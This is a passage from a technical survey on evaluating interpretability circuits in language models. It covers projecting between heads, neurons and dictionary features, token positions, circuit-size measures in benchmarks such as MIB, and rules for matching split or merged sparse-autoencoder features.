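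A head-level reference circuit gives information only about the neurons outside it. A method that returns neurons from a head with no effect on the task has usually made a mistake, but any particular neuron inside a head that matters may or may not matter itself. Projecting head labels onto neurons therefore gives a meaningful measure of precision but not of recall. A fair evaluation of a neuron-level circuit would report its precision against the head labels and replace recall with a faithfulness test of the neurons themselves. Even precision can mislead when two neurons in the same head cancel out, because ablating either one alone affects the task but replacing the whole head does not.

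Downward projection can also distort comparisons between methods. In the results for multi-granular pruning, Edge Pruning removes 43.05 percent of heads on IOI and the same percentage of attention neurons, because it makes no decisions about neurons and every neuron in a kept head counts as kept. Its MLP blocks all count as kept too, because the comparison treats a component as pruned only if it has no remaining connections. The baselines therefore had little chance to score well on neurons. The paper's headline figure is that the new method prunes at least 59.8 percent more neurons than earlier ones. This is a real difference in what the methods return, but it isn't evidence that the earlier methods chose the wrong components.

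### Scoring both levels separately

Another option is to run the search once at each level instead of projecting between them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that brings 13 discovery algorithms into a common format. It gives each head or MLP block one score at node level, and each head coordinate and MLP neuron its own score at neuron level. Neither set of scores is an aggregate of the other.

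Seth and colleagues do this because some of the library's tools prune or fine-tune individual neurons, and a head's score doesn't indicate which of its neurons to keep. But projection rules are still necessary even with separate scores. ACDC decides on connections between whole components, so it is available only at node level, and comparing it with a neuron-level method requires a projection rule. The library's own tool for storing some components at lower numerical precision also has to combine scores into one per component.

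In the library, "MLP neurons" are by default the coordinates through which a block reads from and writes to the residual stream, but they can also be hidden units. Two circuits of "MLP neurons" from the same model may therefore have no units in common, and the only way to compare them is then to project both up to MLP blocks.

### From dictionary features to heads

Dictionary features are easy to project onto heads if they describe the output of a single head. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used this fact in an early test of features against published circuits. Their method has four steps:

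1. Collect prompts on which GPT-2 Small can do a task, along with similar prompts that have no correct answer. For IOI, the second kind uses a third name where the first repeats one. Record every head's output, averaged over token positions.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 200 features on the outputs from just ten prompts. Replace each head output with the number of its most active feature, which serves as its code.
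3. For each head, count the codes that occur on the task prompts and never on the others. This count can be divided by the total number of codes the head uses.
4. Normalise the results across heads and return every head above a cut-off.

The rule resembles proportional credit, with a threshold applied at the end. O'Neill and Bui compared the ranking of heads with the published IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits. The ranking had a higher AUROC than ACDC, SP and HISP in every comparison except one, where ACDC did better on Docstring than a variant they call edge-level. This variant counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads, but it then adds up the counts for each head and also returns a list of heads, so its score doesn't measure whether it found the right connections.

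The method ranked heads well but returned circuits larger than the published ones. At the cut-off that best matched the reference, it returned 40 heads for IOI, compared with 26 in the published circuit, and 29 for Greater-Than, compared with nine. Even if it found every reference head, its precision can't exceed 0.65 on IOI or 0.31 on Greater-Than. The extra heads may not all be mistakes, since the published circuits are incomplete. The 29-head circuit was also closer to the full model than the published one was. Its probability difference was 76.5 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the full model and 71.3 percent for the published heads.

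Some of the extra Greater-Than heads are in the last two layers, where MLP blocks do the work in the published circuit. O'Neill and Bui suggest that these heads may appear to do the MLP blocks' job because the autoencoder was trained only on head outputs. A dictionary trained on one kind of component can't produce a feature that projects onto another kind, so a reference that contains both needs to be limited to the kind the dictionary was trained on before scoring.

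It is also unclear how much the features contributed to the score. O'Neill and Bui tried skipping the autoencoder and ranking heads by how much their average output differed between the two kinds of prompt. With ten prompts, this did worse than ranking them by the autoencoder's codes. With about 500, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and Greater-Than, but adding prompts made it worse on Docstring. A high score after projection onto heads is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

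### Units that belong to no single component

Many dictionary features are not contained in any head or MLP block. A common type comes from an autoencoder trained on the residual stream, the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Suppose such a feature in the toy network has an input of 6, to which A contributes 5, C contributes 4 and B contributes −3. The shares are 5/6, 2/3 and −1/2. They add up to 1, but a negative share has no meaning as credit, and the any-unit rule would count B as found even though B reduces the feature's input. The calculation shows which components wrote the feature on one input to the network, but not that the feature is part of any of them or which later components use it.

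Other features span several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of learned features trained to imitate them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In GPT-2 Small, a feature that reads at layer 8 can write to four MLP blocks, numbered 8 to 11. A scorer could assign the feature to block 8, assign it to all four blocks, or divide it among them by how strongly it writes to each. These choices give different precision and recall, and none has a clear justification. The transcoder learned to reproduce the sum of what the blocks write, so the feature need not correspond to a computation in any one block.

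Autoencoder errors cause a different problem. An autoencoder reproduces an activation $x$ only approximately,

$$x = \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon,$$

where $d_i$ are the feature directions, $f_i$ are their activations and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Researchers often keep the error in the circuit as an extra node because the circuit may fail without it. An error in the reconstruction of head C's output does have a location. Under the any-unit rule, it would earn credit for C even if the method found no feature there. But it is a remainder, with no identified variable that anyone could compare with a reference neuron or feature. The clearest solution is to leave error nodes out of the projected score and report separately how much the circuit depends on them.

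The proportional rule needs a different denominator for features, even when every feature lies within one component. A head has a fixed number of neurons, but its dictionary can have 200 features or 20,000, and a larger dictionary may split one concept across several features. This makes a share of the dictionary arbitrary. A share of the component's measured effect on the task would be more meaningful, though it has the same problem with negative contributions.

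### Tracing Greater-Than with features

When locations don't match, researchers can still compare what the units do. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* makes this comparison for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced part of that task to individual MLP neurons, which promote years after the start year in the prompt and suppress years before it.

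The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features per layer. Its researchers traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten leading answers. They then varied the start year and measured how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed every possible answer, adding up everything the feature writes to later layers. Because they used this sum, they didn't have to assign each feature to a single MLP block.

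| Features recovered | Effect on the answer | Match with the reference neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Large-number features | promote years above about 12 or 15, largely regardless of the start year | right direction, but the boundary doesn't move |
| Narrow features | active only for start years 06 to 14, or only for 11 | depend on the start year, but cover a tiny range |
| Small-number feature | promotes low years when the start year is below 27 | opposite direction |
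| Parity feature | promotes even years after odd start years | no counterpart |
| Multiples-of-five feature | promotes years ending in 0 or 5 | no counterpart |

The tracing recovered features that clearly bear on the task, without the specialised experiments of the original analysis. It did not cleanly recover the moving boundary. For example, one of the most influential features promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. Goodfire suggests that other prompts would reveal many more narrow features, each for its own range of years. Together these might reproduce the boundary, in which case one reference neuron would correspond to many recovered features.

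It is hard to judge how far the two accounts really disagree. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many, which may have filtered out features that matter only for particular years. The features in the table are also a hand-picked subset from the last token position, so we can't use them to calculate precision or recall. The transcoder's token accuracy was only 59 percent, so some differences may come from its errors in imitating the model.

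### Token position

A circuit's resolution also includes where in the text each part acts. The name mover heads in the IOI circuit act at the last token. The usual example sentence has 14 tokens, so if a method returns a name mover head without a position and a scorer counts the head at all 14, the method's precision on that head is 1/14. The alternative is to remove positions from the reference, but then a method gets full credit for a head even if it found the head at the wrong token.

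Ignoring token positions during the search can do more damage. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) examines edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much replacing the value on each edge would change the output. Researchers usually add up an edge's scores over all positions. If an edge scores +5 at one token and −5 at another, the total is zero and the search misses it. An edge with small scores at many tokens can also outrank one that is crucial at a single token.

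To measure these effects, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small by the sum of their absolute scores, then compared this ranking with two others. The top 1 percent of edges differed by 17.1 percent when positive and negative scores could cancel across positions, and by 17.5 percent when only the largest absolute score counted. Changing only the sample of prompts made a difference of less than 4 percent. Researchers face the same choice when they combine neuron scores into a head score. Taking the largest score resembles the any-unit rule, while adding the scores resembles proportional credit.

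Their alternative gives every component a separate node at each position and scores the connections by which a head reads from earlier tokens. The graph is much larger, with about 593,000 edges for an average IOI prompt in GPT-2 Small, but the search can include an edge at one position and omit it at others. On Greater-Than, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-free ones and were about as faithful.

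This works directly only if every prompt has the same layout. "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" put the same word at different positions. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both fall into a span called "subject". The score of an edge $e$ between two spans is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e'),$$

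where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that connect the two spans, and $g_x$ is their score. To test the circuit, they convert it back and keep every token-level edge between the chosen spans. A schema thus needs a projection in both directions, and each has a familiar weakness. Scores can still cancel within a span, and the conversion back includes tokens that may do nothing.

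The size of the spans matters too. Haklay and colleagues had a language model write schemas. For Greater-Than, it put all four digits of the start year into one span, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful than those from a schema written by people. When it also received information about which tokens most affected GPT-2 Small's output, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema did, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared.

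Every prompt must also have its spans in the same order, which rules out some simple datasets. In half of the IOI templates, the recipient's name comes before the repeated name, and in the other half it comes after. Haklay and colleagues split these into two datasets with separate circuits. A single schema could cover both only if it put the two names in one span, which would mix the signals from the two people the circuit has to tell apart.

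## Comparing circuit sizes across units

Almost any method can return a faithful circuit if it keeps most of the network, so researchers compare methods at equal circuit size. This is easy when both circuits are made of the same unit. But 200 dictionary features, 200 neurons and 200 edges correspond to very different amounts of the network, and a method's circuits can look compact just because its unit is small.

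Mueller and colleagues built size into the scores of MIB. Each method ranks the model's edges or nodes, and the benchmark turns the ranking into circuits that contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the model. The faithfulness of these circuits, plotted against size, forms a curve with two summary scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1,

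$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model. Zero is best. A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does gains on CPR but loses on CMD. Both scores need a definition of "1 percent of the model" that works for edges, heads and neurons alike.

### The weighted edge count

MIB converts everything into edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron counts as a fraction of those edges. The size of a circuit is

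$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where the sum runs over the circuit's edges from a node $u$ to a node $v$, $N_u$ is the set of neurons in $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of all neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of possible edges gives a percentage. If a circuit contains half of a head's neurons, each edge out of that head counts as one half. A circuit made of edges includes every neuron of its source nodes, so its size is simply its number of edges.

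In the toy network, eight edges leave heads: three from A, three from B, one from C and one from D. Leaving aside the edges from the input, the sizes are:

| Circuit | Calculation | Weighted edges | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | A→C and C→O | 2 | 25% |
| Method 1: heads A and C | 3 + 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Method 2: 6 neurons of A, 3 of C, 1 of B | 3(0.6) + 1(0.3) + 3(0.1) | 2.4 | 30% |

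Method 1 selected exactly the right heads, but its circuit is twice the size of the reference because it also includes A→D and A→O. Method 2's circuit looks smaller even though it includes a neuron from the wrong head, B. That one neuron adds as much to the circuit's size as all three neurons of C, because B can send its output to three places and C to only one.

This dependence on position is much stronger in a real model. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges in a graph with separate edges for queries, keys and values. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, because it can send its output to 132 later heads through three inputs each, to 12 MLP blocks and to the final output. A head in the last layer has two outgoing edges. The first-layer head's edges alone make up 1.3 percent of the model's total, so they don't fit into any of the four smallest circuits.

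In MIB, Mueller and colleagues ran their node methods on individual neurons because some of the smallest circuits would have been empty if the nodes were whole components. MIB's "node-level" results are therefore results for neurons, scored on an edge scale.

### Node and edge methods in MIB

Most of the methods in MIB are forms of attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over several steps between the original value and its replacement. Exact patching makes each replacement and measures the effect directly.

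MIB also includes a small model trained with the InterpBench method to implement a simplified IOI circuit. Because the circuit's edges are known, Mueller and colleagues could compute an AUROC against them.

| Method | Selects | AUROC, known IOI circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | edges | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | edges | 0.73 | 0.03 |
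| Attribution with integrated gradients (best variant on the known circuit) | edges | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients | neurons | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that node-level circuits do poorly, probably because each node adds many edges. This is plausible for the CMD column. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, circuits below 10 percent of the model can contribute at most 0.1 to the distance, so a CMD of 0.38 means the node circuits stayed unfaithful at much larger sizes too.

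How much a node adds to circuit size can't explain the AUROC column, however, because AUROC compares the ranking of edges and ignores size. Converting node scores into edge scores limits how well they can rank edges, but in the toy network that limit was 0.89, far above 0.30. The quality of the estimates also matters, since integrated gradients raised the neuron score by 0.32 without any change of unit, while the gap between the best neuron and edge methods is only 0.19. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here, which suggests that small differences on this one model mean little.

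Exact patching gives the clearest reason not to attribute differences in score to resolution alone. It selects edges and measures every effect directly, yet it has the lowest AUROC in the table and the best CMD on GPT-2 Small. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CMD was 0.49, worse than both neuron methods (0.33 and 0.20). Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

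Node methods sometimes score higher than edge methods. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the two neuron methods had CPR scores of 1.69 and 1.87, while no edge method exceeded 1.05. The neurons they found pushed strongly towards the right answer. Their CMD scores on the same task were worse than those of the best edge methods, so these circuits performed well without behaving much like the full model.

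*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same size measure. The entrants ranked edges or whole paths from input to output. The path method is a useful test because a path is more specific than an edge. The path method's CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, again worse than MIB's neuron methods. The report gives no scores for the new methods on the known circuit.

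### Equal weights for unequal neurons

The weighted edge count treats a head's neurons as interchangeable, so any three of C's ten neurons add 0.3 to a circuit's size. This is acceptable on its own, because size doesn't have to measure importance and the count also treats all edges as equal, but it causes problems when neurons and edges are measured on the same scale.

Suppose again that three neurons in A and two in C carry out the whole task. A circuit of these five neurons has a size of 3(0.3) + 1(0.2) = 1.1, or 14 percent of the eight edges, compared with 25 percent for the reference, although both circuits describe the same mechanism. A method that could also drop A's unused connections would reduce the size to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, or 6 percent. Because edge methods can drop only edges and neuron methods only neurons, a comparison at equal size partly measures what each method can leave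 out.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that neurons contribute very unequally. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks (experts). Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The neurons that matter also change from token to token, so no fixed weight per neuron would be right for every input.

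A circuit's measured size also depends on which neurons the scorer counts. MIB's neurons are usually coordinates of a component's output, while Tigges and colleagues studied hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits contained about a hundredth as many neurons when they were built from hidden neurons instead of output coordinates. If a scorer measured size as a share of the MLP block, the gap would grow to about 350 times in Llama 3.1 8B, where each block has 3.5 times as many hidden neurons as output coordinates. A neuron method could therefore do much better in a benchmark like MIB if it selected hidden neurons and the benchmark counted them.

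The formula has no natural denominator for dictionary features, because dictionary size is arbitrary. Training a larger dictionary could make a circuit look smaller, even if most of the added features never became active. Counting features directly avoids this problem, but a larger dictionary can then make the same circuit look bigger by splitting its features.

### Splitting a node can make a circuit minimal

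Minimality, the absence of unnecessary parts, sounds like a property of the mechanism rather than of the unit. Niels and Iván, who analysed circuit metrics as part of a research training programme, show that it depends on the unit too. They use the test by Wang and colleagues, which asks of each node $v$ in a circuit $C$ whether there is a set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

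is large, where $F$ is performance on the task. In other words, removing $v$ has to make a difference at least once, possibly after the removal of some other nodes.

In their example, node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model's output is the sum of all three. Removing a node sets its value to zero.

- *Coarse graph:* one node, O, contains both constants and outputs 0. Removing O never changes anything, so the circuit {A, O} is not minimal.
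- *Fine graph:* −1 and +1 are separate nodes. Removing either one alone makes the sum wrong, so the circuit {A, −1, +1} is minimal.

The network computes the same thing in both cases. Here the unnecessary parts are harder to find in the finer graph, though one would expect the opposite. Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of whole groups of nodes, which would show that −1 and +1 can be removed together. In a large circuit, however, researchers can test only a sample of the groups.

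The same example shows how exact patching can go wrong at a fine resolution. Tested one at a time, A, −1 and +1 all appear equally important because removing any one of them makes the answer wrong. In the coarse graph, the same test correctly attributes all the importance to A and none to O. With MIB's ablation, neither constant would appear important, because replacing a constant with its value from another input leaves it unchanged. But two nodes whose outputs vary with the input and always cancel would still cause the problem.

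Niels and Iván also describe the opposite case, in which a finer graph makes a minimal circuit non-minimal. They add a node Σ that sums −1 and +1 before passing the result on. Removing Σ from the intact circuit changes nothing, so they treat it as unnecessary. But the formal test allows other nodes to be removed first. Removing −1 makes the answer wrong, and then removing Σ corrects it, so Σ counts as necessary under the test. Their example therefore works only if nodes are removed one at a time from the intact circuit.

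MIB measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes instead of applying a yes-or-no test of minimality. A method that ranks A first reaches full faithfulness with a smaller circuit than one that needs all three nodes. The result is still relative to the unit because circuit size depends on the weighted edge count.

### Neurons against dictionary features

Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of dictionary features on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Researchers had long assumed that neuron circuits had to be much larger. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were only somewhat larger than feature circuits. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, an attribution method that treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear when it computes gradients. RelP also needs only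 one backward pass through the model, while they used ten for integrated gradients.

Features therefore seemed to give smaller circuits partly because earlier studies compared them with output coordinates, and partly because neurons were ranked poorly. Neither reason depends on how many parts the model uses for the task.

The rules for counting units also differ. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so their 200 neurons may include fewer than 200 distinct ones. MIB's formula doesn't distinguish token positions and would count each neuron once. The feature circuits can also include the autoencoder's error as a node, and this whole vector counts as one unit, just as a single feature does.

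Counting edges instead of neurons gives a very different circuit size for the same task. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 edges between them on each example, and removed edges. Their best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. But about 200 neurons with all their connections intact were almost perfectly faithful, and 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 edges among themselves. In MIB, selecting edges made circuits smaller, whereas here the list of neurons is far shorter than the list of edges and reproduces the model better.

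### Whether one neuron is one thing

Counting neurons would be more informative if each neuron did one job. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron's two poles can do different things. On this view, the natural unit to count is the pole. Cammarata cautions that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing", a difficulty that dictionary features share.

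*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, supports part of this view. It examines what neurons add to the model's output rather than what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Because its output is the same for both prompts, it makes sense to count it as one unit in both circuits.

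One concept or fact can involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A neuron count can therefore be much higher than the number of steps in a mechanism, even if every neuron is easy to interpret.

Counts and shares can also move in opposite directions as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. The models use these neurons to predict text in general, not to do one task.

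| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The larger model needs a smaller share of its neurons but about 20 times as many in total. The share is suited to comparing how selective two models are, while the number is closer to how much a person would have to read. Even within one model, the share depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 percent of the neurons in the experts chosen for each token but left intact an additional expert that is always on. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when that expert is included.

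The most useful unit for a reader may be larger than any of these. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their automatic search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying "Austin". They consider full neuron circuits still too large for people to interpret easily and call for principled ways of grouping neurons. A dictionary with one feature for each group would represent the same steps with only six units, but the weighted edge count cannot count a group of neurons as one unit.

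## Scoring split and merged dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders often divide a model's activity into different features than the reference does. They may split one reference feature into several or merge several into one. Anyone scoring the resulting dictionary has to decide which recovered features correspond to which reference features before computing precision and recall.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

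A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations, and a decoder, which adds up the corresponding directions to approximate $x$:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average over many activations of

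$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most activations to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input.

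Neither term depends on which features the model uses, so the dictionary with the lowest loss can differ from the true one. Suppose a model has a direction $p$ for animals and a perpendicular direction $q$ for dogs, and a text about a dog contains both with strength 1. Separate features for $p$ and $q$ need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct $p + q$. A single feature pointing along $p + q$ needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dog feature that includes "animal", together with an animal feature that stays off for dogs. This is *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. In an example from *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), a feature for female names fires on all of them except "Lily", because another feature already covers that name.

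In *feature splitting*, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Larger dictionaries can also combine independent features. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a dictionary with nine, one for each coloured shape, can describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two.

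Small dictionaries can instead blend true features together. Suppose $p$ is present in every input of some kind and $q$ in half of them, but the dictionary has only one feature for both. If this feature always writes $p$, the squared error is 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the rest, which averages 1/2. If it writes $p + q/2$, the error is 1/4 on every input. The blend is the better solution, at least before counting the sparsity penalty, though it matches neither true feature exactly. David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso named this effect *feature hedging* in 2025.

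### Four matching rules

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between reference feature $i$ and recovered feature $j$. Researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between the two directions, or the equivalent quantity for the two features' activations over a dataset. With a threshold $\tau$, the common rules are:

- *Best match:* reference feature $i$ counts as found if $\max_j s_{ij} \geq \tau$.
- *Mutual nearest neighbours:* $i$ and $j$ match if $s_{ij} \geq \tau$, $j = \arg\max_k s_{ik}$ and $i = \arg\max_k s_{kj}$, so that each is the other's best match.
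- *One-to-one assignment:* choose the largest possible set of pairs with $s_{ij} \geq \tau$ in which no feature appears twice. The same rule can also match groups of heads.
- *Groups:* link every pair with $s_{ij} \geq \tau$, and treat each connected set of features as one group. A stricter, many-to-one version lets several recovered features share a reference feature but gives each recovered feature only one.

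At a given threshold, one-to-one assignment finds at least as many reference features as mutual nearest neighbours, and best match finds at least as many as one-to-one assignment. Unrestricted groups give the same recall as best match, because a reference feature shares a group with a recovered feature exactly when it has at least one link.

One-to-one matching rules can give very low scores when the reference is itself a learned dictionary. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on three small language models, changing only the random seed between runs. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features had a mutual nearest neighbour in a dictionary trained on the same model with another seed. If one such dictionary were the reference, a second run of the same method would have recall below 4 percent.

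When they instead removed 30 percent of the weights of Gemma 3 1B and trained a new dictionary on the damaged model, 52 or 67 percent of features matched, depending on how they chose which weights to remove. The two dictionaries in this comparison appear to have started from the same seed, so some of the agreement may come from the shared seed rather than the model.

### Three features and four scores

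Suppose a dataset has 300 inputs, and reference features f1, f2 and f3 each fire on a different 100 of them. The recovered features g1 and g2 each fire on half of f1's inputs, while g3 fires on all of f2's and f3's inputs. Every activation is 0 or 1.

| Rule | Matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one assignment | g1–f1, g3–f2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Free splits | g1–f1, g2–f1, g3–f2 | 2/3 | 1 |
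| Free splits and merges | g1–f1, g2–f1, g3–f2, g3–f3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best match, in both directions | same as above | 1 | 1 |

Mutual nearest neighbours give the same result as one-to-one assignment here, once ties are broken at random.

All of these scores depend on the threshold. The similarity between the activations of g1 and f1 is $50/\sqrt{50 \times 100} = 0.71$, and between those of g3 and f2 it is $100/\sqrt{200 \times 100}$, which is also 0.71. At a threshold of 0.7 every match in the table counts, while at 0.75 none do and every score is zero. In general, if a feature splits into $n$ equal parts, each part has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the whole. At a threshold of 0.7, the parts therefore match the whole if there are two of them but not if there are three, even under a rule meant not to penalize splits.

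A threshold on the cosine between directions restricts merges, because a merge of $n$ perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. It does not limit the number of parts in a split, since all of them can point in exactly the same direction as the original. The same threshold restricts splits when applied to activations.

It is reasonable to score splits more leniently than merges, because a split loses no information about the reference. If g1 or g2 fires, we know that f1 is present. If g3 fires, we can't tell whether f2 or f3 is present, which matters a great deal if only one of them belongs to the circuit. However, a method that returns g1 without g2 covers only half of f1's cases, so it should get half credit for f1.

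### Preventing free merges

Free merging also gives a perfect score to a useless unit. Let g\* fire on all 300 inputs. It fires whenever f1, f2 or f3 does, so a rule based only on coverage gives it recall and precision of 1, though it carries no information about which of the three is present.

Cao and colleagues examined a unit like this in a real dictionary, a feature that was active on 20 percent of test tokens and had no meaning they could identify. A common test counts one feature as a more general version, or "parent", of another if the first fires whenever the second does. By that test, this feature was a perfect parent of most of the interpretable features in its dictionary.

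Several penalties can prevent such results, with different effects on the example:

| Scoring rule | Recall of g1, g2 and g3 | Recall of g\* alone |
|---|---|---|
| Free merges | 1 | 1 |
| Activation similarity of at least 0.7 for each match | 1 | 0 |
| At most two reference features per unit | 1 | 2/3 |
| Reference features share a merged unit's credit | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of the information recovered | 0.58 | 0 |

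The threshold excludes g\* because its similarity to each reference feature is 0.58. But g3 passes, so merging two features still carries no penalty. A cap on the number of features per unit is crude, and it has to depend on how many features the reference contains. Sharing credit is simple and penalizes every merge. For example, f2 and f3 get half a point each because they share g3.

The last row measures how much the recovered features reveal about the reference. Identifying one of three equally likely features takes $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The recovered features reveal only whether the feature is f1, which provides 0.92 bits, or 58 percent of the total. This measure penalises merges but ignores splits, so a dictionary with a separate feature for each of the 300 inputs would also score 1. It therefore needs an accompanying precision measure or size limit.

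Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. Each feature gets a weight proportional to its average squared activation, and the weights in each dictionary add up to 1. A plan $P$ specifies how much weight moves from each feature in one dictionary to each feature in the other. Ignoring a term that spreads the weight slightly and makes the calculation easier, the plan minimises

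$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = 2(1 - s_{ij}), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the weights of the features and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of their activations. A feature can't receive more than its own weight, so a minor feature can't claim to represent several major ones.

In the example, f1 sends half of its weight to g1 and half to g2, while f2 and f3 send all of theirs to g3. The total cost is 0.59, on a scale where 0 means identical activations and 2 means that the features never fire together. The cost for g\* is 0.85. It is the only recovered feature, so it has all the weight and the weight limits don't restrict it. Its cost comes entirely from its low similarity to each reference feature.

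The plan also gives partial credit for absorption. In an idealised case with only two features, where the specific feature absorbs 30 percent of the general feature's squared activation, the plan assigns 30 percent of the general feature's weight to the specific feature and 70 percent to what remains of the general one. In a full dictionary, other features can also receive some of that weight, so the shares may not match the absorbed fraction exactly.

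Partial credit can depend heavily on which feature is the reference. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two dictionaries for a small model of children's stories and found a feature in each for words like "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, 98.75 percent of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this was only 54.76 percent of the weight the second received. A single recovered feature therefore covers almost all of the reference if the first feature is the reference, but only a little over half if the second is. These shares apply to one set of texts and one measure of similarity, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that they don't show that two features mean the same thing or affect the output equally.

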